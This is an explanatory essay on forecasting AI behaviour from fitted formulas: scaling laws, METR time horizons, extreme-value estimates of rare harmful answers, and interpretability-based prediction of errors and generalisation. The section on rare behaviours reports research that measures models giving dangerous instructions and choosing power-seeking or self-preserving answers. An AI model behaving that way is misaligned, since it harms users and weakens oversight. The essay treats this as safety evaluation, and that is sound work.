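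These are the verdicts on the physicist of 1860 who trusts the formula but not the ether:

| Account | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Deduction from a true general law | He can explain the shift of the bands but not the formula |
| Woodward | Correct answers about what interventions would do | He can explain the gain in speed, within limits he does not know |
| Salmon | The real causes and processes | He has no explanation |
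| Craver | The parts and how they interact | He can only describe the drag |
| De Regt | Skilled use of an intelligible theory | He has some understanding, if the formula is part of a wider theory |
| Duhem | A simple system that links many laws | He needs a wider theory but not a mechanism |
| Van Fraassen | A theory that is right about everything observable | He needs no mechanism, but the formula fails at high speeds |
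| Einstein, on the word "understanding" | A constructive theory | He does not understand the drag |

Only Salmon, Craver and Einstein, in his remark, count the missing mechanism against Fresnel, and they do so because having a mechanism is already part of what they mean by explanation or understanding.

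## Formulas that predict AI behaviour without a mechanism

Unlike Fresnel's formula, the formulas that AI researchers use for forecasting have adjustable constants, which are fitted to earlier results of the same kind. Each formula therefore summarizes existing measurements at first and becomes a forecast when someone applies it beyond them. Researchers use these formulas to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, how long a task the next models can complete, and how often a model will give a dangerous answer once it has millions of users.

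### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's error to its size, training data or computing power. For a language model the error is usually the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 9. To fit a law for size, researchers train several models in the same way with different numbers of weights, N, and measure each one's loss on text that they kept out of training. They then choose the constants E, A and α that bring this curve closest to the measurements:

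L = E + A/N^α

E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as the model grows.

Suppose three small models have losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2, and each is ten times as large as the one before. The loss falls by 1.0 and then by 0.5. If each further tenfold increase halves the drop again, E is 1.7 and α is about 0.30, and the curve gives the losses of models that nobody has trained yet:

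| Number of weights | Loss | Part of the loss above E | Typical probability of the next word | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1 in 40 | Measured |
| 100 million | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1 in 15 | Measured |
| 1 billion | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1 in 9 | Measured |
| 10 billion | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |
| 100 billion | 1.83 | 0.125 | 1 in 6 | Forecast |

The forecast can be made without knowing what any weight does, but it is sensitive to errors in the measurements. If the billion-weight model had a loss of 2.25 instead of 2.2, the same calculation would give 1.96 for 100 billion weights, so an error of 0.05 in the measurement would produce an error of 0.13 in the forecast.

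Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss fell as a power of model size, training data and computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights. The formula implied that the biggest models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and outperformed a model four times as large that had been trained on less than a quarter as much text. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

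### Several mechanisms for one curve

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) mention two broad groups of earlier proposals, one about approximating functions and the other about learning skills, and add one of their own.

The first group concerns the geometry of the data. Suppose the possible inputs lie near a surface with d dimensions, and a larger network can divide this surface into more pieces and fit each one separately. With N pieces, each has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the error depends on a power of that width, the loss follows a power law, and the exponent gets smaller as d gets larger. Using ten times as many pieces makes each one a tenth as wide along a line, but only about a fifth narrower in ten dimensions. A researcher would need to know d for human language to predict the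 exponent.

In the second group, a network learns separate skills or facts, starting with the most common, and the remaining loss comes from those it has not learned. If the frequency of the i-th skill is proportional to 1/i^1.5 and a network learns the first N skills, the total frequency of the rest falls roughly as 1/N^0.5. If the frequencies are proportional to 1/i^1.2, the exponent is only 0.2. Here too, the exponent has to come from measurements of the data.

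Liu and colleagues start from the fact that a language model has to represent more words and concepts, which they call features, than it has dimensions. It stores each feature as a direction in a space of m dimensions, where m is the model's width. A model may have more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) but only a few thousand dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, overlapping features also register slightly, and this interference adds to the loss. For many directions spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss, which gives an exponent of 1.

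They tested the idea on a small network that compresses a long list of feature values into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list. They controlled how many features the network represented by changing one training setting. When nearly all the features shared the m numbers, the loss fell roughly as 1/m across a wide range of feature frequency distributions. When the network represented only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, and the exponent matched the one calculated from the skills account. If the frequencies fell off very steeply, the exponent changed even in networks that represented nearly all the features.

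The superposition account is the only one of the three that gives an exponent without anyone having to measure the data first, at least when frequencies don't fall too steeply. In four families of openly available language models, Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width, which is close to the predicted 1, though the gap is more than twice the stated margin. Their account also roughly matches the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for the number of weights, N. If depth grows in proportion to width, m, then N grows as the cube of m, so 1/m becomes 1/N^(1/3), an exponent of about 0.33.

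*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the measurements on real models concern the language-model head, the last step, which turns internal values into probabilities for the next word. These measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but do not identify what produces the scaling of loss throughout the network.

No measurement of the light's speed could distinguish Fresnel's mechanism from Stokes's. The mechanisms proposed for scaling laws should be easier to tell apart, because they give the same shape of curve but depend on different things. The skills account implies that the exponent should change if researchers train networks on data with altered skill frequencies, while the superposition account implies that it should hardly change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends a test of this kind, of whether interference predicts how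 the loss responds to changes in width or feature statistics. Both accounts may be partly right, since one part of a network could be limited by crowded representations while other parts are still learning skills.

### From loss to particular tasks

People who use a model care about whether it can answer a question or write a program, and its loss does not tell them that directly. Researchers therefore fit a second formula that converts the loss x into a score y on some task, such as

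y = a e^(cx) + b

with three more constants, a, b and c. This step is much less reliable than the first. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On some of the others, larger models did worse, or the score rose and then fell. Elsewhere the results were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or improved abruptly.

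Abrupt improvement is especially hard to forecast because the near-chance scores of small models give little indication of where the rise will begin. Sometimes the scoring rule causes the jump. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, and the digits are independent, the whole answer is right only 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, this rises to 59 per cent. Scoring the digits separately would show steadier progress. But Lourie and colleagues note that a different score does not remove every jump.

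Small choices in the experiment can also reverse a result. In the data that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, researchers had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. When the loss was measured on a sample of C4, models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner. When it was measured on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their answers were the same.

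Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which the two studies found different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study found irregular scores and the other found a clean scaling law. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend, so there seemed to be none. Better methods may make such forecasts more reliable, but for now Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to plot their own results and check that a law fits before relying on it.

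*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes the record as mixed but identifies one condition under which loss is a good guide. If the pretraining data stay the same, models with equal loss have similar abilities, even when they differ in size, design or how they split text. A change of training data is therefore a reason to doubt an old formula, as is a new scoring rule or a task on which every model so far has scored near chance. Performance may also jump beyond the largest model tested without any of these warning signs.

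### METR's time horizons

A developer can fit a scaling law because it controls how its models are trained. People outside the company need another way to follow progress, and many use the time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley non-profit METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon measures difficulty rather than the time an AI agent spends working, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

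METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and a program marks most of the results. From these results METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

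ln(p/(1 − p)) = u − w log₂ t

The constants u and w describe one model. If t is in minutes, u is 5 and w is 1, both sides of the equation are zero at t = 32, so the model's 50 per cent horizon is 32 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 95 per cent chance of success on a four-minute task and a 27 per cent chance on a 64-minute task. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 12 minutes.

A second fit relates the horizons to the models' release dates. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line whose slope gives a doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. An S-shaped curve would look much the same before it began to level off, and small differences in the early data would greatly change the estimate of its upper limit.

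The first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would have reached only about six hours after twenty months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The forecast got the direction right but was more than four times too low.

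The original analysis included the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024. A doubling time of four months would have given almost exactly 27 hours. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the years used for the fit, and the older data could not show which choice was right. The comparison is also rough because the tasks changed in the meantime.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several other measures of capability sped up around when developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A line fitted to release dates includes no information about training methods, so it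 can't be used to predict when a new method will change its slope.

A 27-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) at the November rate, and to about 90 hours at the older rate.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are uncertain, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in them. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon should be twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had hired stronger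 people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The choice of tasks can matter more. When a larger task set replaced the original in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, ask whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. In METR's usual curve, each doubling of task length makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. Both changes are tenfold increases and look the same on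 METR's chart, so equal distances on the chart do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

A horizon is also of limited help in predicting success on a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve gives a reasonable average, but it can't be used to tell which group a new two-hour task belongs to.

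The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same two-constant curve as the 50 per cent horizon, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability. METR (2026) notes that getting better at hard tasks can flatten the curve and make a model's 80 per cent horizon appear shorter. A company that wants 99 per cent reliability has even less evidence to rely on, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

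In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Users of Fresnel's formula had no such notice about high speeds. The harder tasks in the November report extend the measured range, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The trend is harder to extend to work that requires judgement. In one such task in the November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but we cannot infer how fast from the doubling time for software.

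The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the trend already overstates what AI can do at work. He compared estimated METR horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own horizon for real work and 41 times Google's. Naam converted the METR estimates from scores on another capability index, which could account for part of the gap. A large gap is still plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees often rely on earlier conversations and on knowing a project well. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that a long horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. The comparison is evidence against using the trend to forecast office work, but only weak evidence against the trend on METR's own tasks.

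### Forecasting rare answers from samples

A company may test a model on a thousand questions and then release it to people who ask a billion. If one question in a million leads the model to explain how to make a poisonous gas, the test will almost certainly miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from the test alone.

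A model can give different answers to the same query, so they define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both produce refusals in a test, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. Researchers can calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence, without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word in it. This calculation uses the model's output probabilities but not its internal workings.

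After measuring the elicitation probability p for every test query, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ. To forecast the most dangerous of 100,000 queries, they set n to 100,000, solve for ψ and convert the answer back to a probability. The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n becomes ten times larger.

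Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one at the top 1 per cent mark has a probability of one in a hundred million, and the very highest has one in ten thousand. Two points are enough to fix the line in this example:

| Position of the query | Probability of the harmful answer | −log₁₀ p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | 8 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 4 | Measured |
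| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | Forecast |

Here a is about −3.3 and b about −14.3. No query in the test had more than a one in ten thousand chance of getting a harmful answer, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in ten. Chance strongly affects the forecast because the line depends on so few queries. If the highest of the 1,000 had happened to have a probability of one in a thousand, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.38 instead of 0.1.

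Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gave Jones and colleagues a reason to expect a straight line. According to the theory, the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three general forms, and one of these, the Gumbel form, gives the line they use. This result comes from the mathematics of large samples, so it applies to neural networks as well as to floods or insurance claims. But it does not guarantee that ten queries out of a thousand are extreme enough for the form to apply.

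Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous mistake, forecasting too low a risk, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line through the top ten.

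Most of these tests covered one exact sentence for each substance, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model that chooses such an answer may not act on it in practice.

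Small risks per query can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk for up to 500,000 queries, some of which were reused. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These tests cover increases of up to about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But in the example above, the measurements cover only one tenfold increase, and going from 100,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by four more. The forecast for the worst query would then be 87 per cent. The formula's forecast always approaches 100 per cent as the number of queries grows, so it would exaggerate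 the risk from a model whose chance of giving the harmful answer never exceeded, say, 1 per cent on any query. In one of their applications, Jones and colleagues found that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that the excess grew the further they extrapolated.

A developer can check whether the top ten scores lie near a straight line, but this does not show whether future users will ask different kinds of questions. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, but someone trying to misuse a model may keep changing the request until it works. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast with real queries after release to detect changes in what people ask.

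Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer to each request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could have inflated the second figure. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would have at least one false alarm.

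Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording poorly predicts the risk when people phrase the request differently. But estimates for a whole set of queries accurately predicted both the average and the worst risk on queries outside the set.

They got these estimates with fewer samples by making a version of each model that misbehaves more often and correcting for the difference. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in ten thousand. Sampling the original directly would take about 10,000 attempts to produce one such answer. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20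 times fewer samples.

Unlike Jones and colleagues, they had to work inside the model. They compared its average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its activations while it wrote an answer. They did not need to know how the model uses those activations to decide whether to refuse. The correction works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. They checked the correction by directly sampling 10,000 answers per request, but a sample of that size would rarely include a harmful answer whose probability is far below one in ten thousand.

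## Does knowing the internals improve predictions on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can fit a scaling law or a time horizon without knowing how a network works, but the fit may fail when conditions change. Two studies tested whether knowing the internals helps then. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a language model's answers would be correct. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which rule each of several hundred small models would follow on inputs unlike its training data.

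### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with eight billion weights. They gave it five tasks:

- Price range: does an item's price lie between two given prices?
- Repeated name: after "William and Elizabeth were working at the school. William decided to give a computer to", give the name that appears only once.
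- City: name the country that a city is in.
- Exam: answer multiple-choice questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law.
- Harry Potter: pretend not to know the books when asked which book a passage comes from.

For each task they also wrote two unfamiliar versions that the same method would solve correctly. For example, they changed dollar signs to another currency or replaced American names with those of Chinese poets. They picked changes that made the model less accurate so there would be more errors to predict.

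The simplest predictor is the model's confidence, which Huang and colleagues calculated as the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. For a two-word answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is −0.40, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.67.

A probe instead uses the model's activations. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from questions whose answers they have already marked right or wrong. They often take the activations from the end of the question because probes have worked well there before. They don't need to know whether the model uses those activations to produce its answer.

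Huang and colleagues proposed predictors that use only causal features, which are parts of the activations that experiments have shown to carry a particular step of the computation. Changing these parts changes the answer in a predictable way.

### Copying one step of the computation

In the price task, the model answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." Interpretability researchers had earlier proposed that models do this with two checks, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit, and answer yes if both pass.

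Researchers look for where the model stores the result of a check by running the model on two questions and copying a small part of the activations from one run into the other. Suppose one question is about a $7 item and the other is about a $3 item, which fails the lower check. If the part copied from the $3 run holds the result of that check, the answer in the $7 run should change from yes to no, even though $7 is within the range. A search procedure adjusts which part to copy so that the answer matches the account's prediction as often as possible. In Llama, the best matches came from copying activations at the position of the item's price, around layers 8 to 10 for one check and 11 to 12 for the other.

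Huang and colleagues then used these places to judge answers to unfamiliar questions, a method they call counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on an unfamiliar question, such as whether a £7 item costs between £5 and £10, and record its answer. Suppose it is yes.
2. Work out what the checks must have found if the model used its usual method. A yes means that both passed.
3. Take a familiar question that the model answered correctly, such as the one about the $3 item, and replace the result of its lower check with the result from the £7 run.
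4. See whether the answer changes as the account predicts. Here it should change from no to yes, because $3 is already below the upper limit.
5. Repeat this with other familiar questions and with the upper check. The score is the fraction of swaps that give the predicted answer.

If nine out of ten swaps work, the score is 0.9 and the answer about the £7 item is probably right. If only three work, the model probably reached its "yes" answer in some other way. A high score shows that the model used the result of the check normally, but that result could itself be wrong, so some wrong answers may still score well.

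The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect when a model rarely fails. Its main practical disadvantage is that ten swaps take about ten times as much computation as producing the answer once. An alternative that takes less computation, value probing, trains a classifier to read the result of a check directly and treats an unclear reading as a sign of error.

### How much the causal method gained

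Huang and colleagues compared the predictors by AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83.

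Counterfactual simulation raised the average on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. This figure is in percentage points, from about 0.72 for the best earlier method to 0.86. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Predictor | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words of the answer | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.88 | 0.71 |
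| Probe at the location of a causal feature | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe did almost as well as counterfactual simulation, so someone who tested only those inputs would have had little reason to study the mechanism. On unfamiliar inputs, the probe's score fell by 0.17 and the simulation's by only 0.04. The two probes are the same kind of classifier, so the difference between their scores comes from where they read the activations. Reading them in the right place accounts for nearly half of the simulation's lead over the ordinary probe on unfamiliar inputs, and the swaps account for the rest.

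The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the results for each unfamiliar version, with the best of four ways of calculating confidence:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy (%) | Best confidence score | Probe at the end of the question | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: new currency | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | **0.856** |
| Price range: typing errors | 96 → 80 | 0.777 | 0.840 | **0.875** |
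| Repeated name: Chinese names | 98 → 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | **0.997** |
| Repeated name: rephrased | 98 → 71 | 0.650 | 0.444 | **0.815** |
| City: another language | 90 → 86 | 0.908 | 0.808 | **0.939** |
| City: different examples | 90 → 78 | 0.739 | 0.858 | **0.931** |
| Exam: new option labels | 65 → 60 | 0.761 | **0.784** | 0.765 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | **0.810** |
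| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97 → 96 | **0.931** | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased | 97 → 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | **0.772** |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten cases, though its leads on typing errors and on the rephrased Harry Potter questions were within the variation between repeated runs. The probe did better when the exam options were labelled Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta instead of A to D, and confidence did better when the Harry Potter passages were longer. Confidence also did slightly better on the familiar exam questions, at 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because their account of the exam task is very incomplete. It covers how the model selects an option, a step common to all the questions, but not how the model works out the algebra or the law.

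The best earlier method also varied from case to case. Choosing the best non-causal predictor for each case after seeing the results would give an average of about 0.80, which would cut the causal method's lead to 0.06. But nobody could make that choice without marked answers to the unfamiliar questions.

In a further experiment with cities, simulation's advantage over confidence grew with unfamiliarity. Each question followed two examples that used cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and confidence scored 0.933 and simulation 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent, and the best confidence score dropped to 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931.

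### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Each model had one to three layers. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

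The two rules give the same answer for most simple examples. "(())" is true under both, and "()))" is false under both. But ")(" is true under the counting rule, because it has one bracket of each kind, and false under the nesting rule, because it closes before it opens. Li and colleagues kept all strings on which the two rules differ out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as the unfamiliar test inputs.

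Every model labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 models labelled every string true, as the counting rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90 per cent of them false, close to the nesting rule. Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule and labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. A model's accuracy on familiar strings was therefore almost useless for predicting which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

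Li and colleagues looked for a clue in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. A head gives each position a weight. In the string "())(", the running count of opening brackets minus closing ones is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third bracket breaks the nesting rule. If a head gives that bracket a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, its weights mark the violation. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights separated violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both. Either group could have the larger weights.

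They predicted that any model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head labelled most unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. Only 68 per cent of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so its presence did not identify all of them.

Li and colleagues also checked the forecast on models they had not used to fit the predictors. They compared the heads with five general statistics about attention and with the training settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. AUC-ROC here is the chance that a model in the nesting group ranks above one outside it:

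| Predictor | New models, settings already seen | New models, settings not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When people knew how similar models had turned out, they could predict better from the training settings alone than from the internals. That advantage disappeared when the settings were new, but the internals remained useful. Li and colleagues could test only six new combinations of settings, so the exact figures for new settings are less certain than the overall pattern.

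### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Most of the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. A model with either type probably follows the nesting rule.

To test whether the heads helped apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a model give equal weight to all positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less closely, as expected if those heads help apply it. But models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely, so those heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

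The ablation result depends on sorting heads by their weights on the unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues instead sorted them by their weights on familiar strings, as they had for the main forecast, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar strings. Sorting heads by their unfamiliar weights also gives accurate predictions, so the heads that suppress the rule are still informative, but they are not typical of the heads behind the main forecast.

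The experiment also casts doubt on causal tests that use only familiar inputs. Equalizing the weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6 per cent on average, and the size of this drop was only weakly related to the effect on unfamiliar strings. A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings could easily have concluded that the heads did not matter.

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

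In 59 of the 79 models, at least one attention head in the first three layers put substantial weight on the main clause's auxiliary. About 76 per cent of these models used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about two thirds of all 79, so knowing about the heads modestly improves prediction. Ablating the heads changed the result by less than one percentage point, so the attention pattern neither supported nor suppressed the rule here.

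The sign-matching heads suppress the nesting rule, although their presence still predicts it, so "this head applies the nesting rule" would not describe them faithfully. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, had already argued from bracket models that intervention is not the only basis for explaining behaviour. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they count an interpretation as successful if it predicts what a model will do. They use attention patterns as traces of a rule, much as many physicists used Fresnel's coefficient without accepting his account of the ether.

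### How both results can be right

The two groups were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model and asked which activations would still indicate errors when the questions changed. Features that the answer depends on have an advantage there, because a probe using other features may have learned a pattern that accompanied right answers only in familiar questions. Li and colleagues compared many models and asked what distinguished those that had learned one rule from those that had learned another. A by-product of training can distinguish them whether or not it contributes to the answer.

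Neither study rules out the other's finding. Li and colleagues did not test whether a fully worked-out mechanism for nesting would have given better predictions than their traces. Huang and colleagues had only one main model, so they could not look for traces that distinguish one trained model from another.

Counterfactual simulation relies on a mechanism found on familiar inputs, but it tests that mechanism again for every new question by checking whether the copied part still has its expected effect. This matters because Li and colleagues give evidence that causal roles change on unfamiliar inputs. If the expected effect is missing, the score falls, which is the intended warning.

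Counterfactual simulation requires the model to process and answer the unfamiliar question first, so it is not a forecast in the strict sense. A developer could use it to stop a doubtful answer from reaching a user, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to release a model, when nobody has yet seen the questions. Li and colleagues' forecast needs only the model's internals on familiar inputs, so it could in principle be made before release.

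### Larger models and the 2026 follow-ups

Li and colleagues' design needs many similar models with known results, but a company that trains a new model with billions of weights does not have 270 versions of it to compare. The study's largest bracket models had about 150,000 weights, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in large models. They also chose tasks for which they already knew the possible rules. Their study shows that predictive traces can exist, but it gives no way to find the ones that matter in a deployed system.

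Huang and colleagues tested a model that people could use, though it was far smaller than the leading systems. They tried a 13-billion-weight model on the familiar version of the city task, where simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence score was 0.649. They did not run the simulation on a 70-billion-weight model because it needed too much computation. Each task also had a known structure, whereas a request to plan a project or write a long program has no comparable list of checks to copy.

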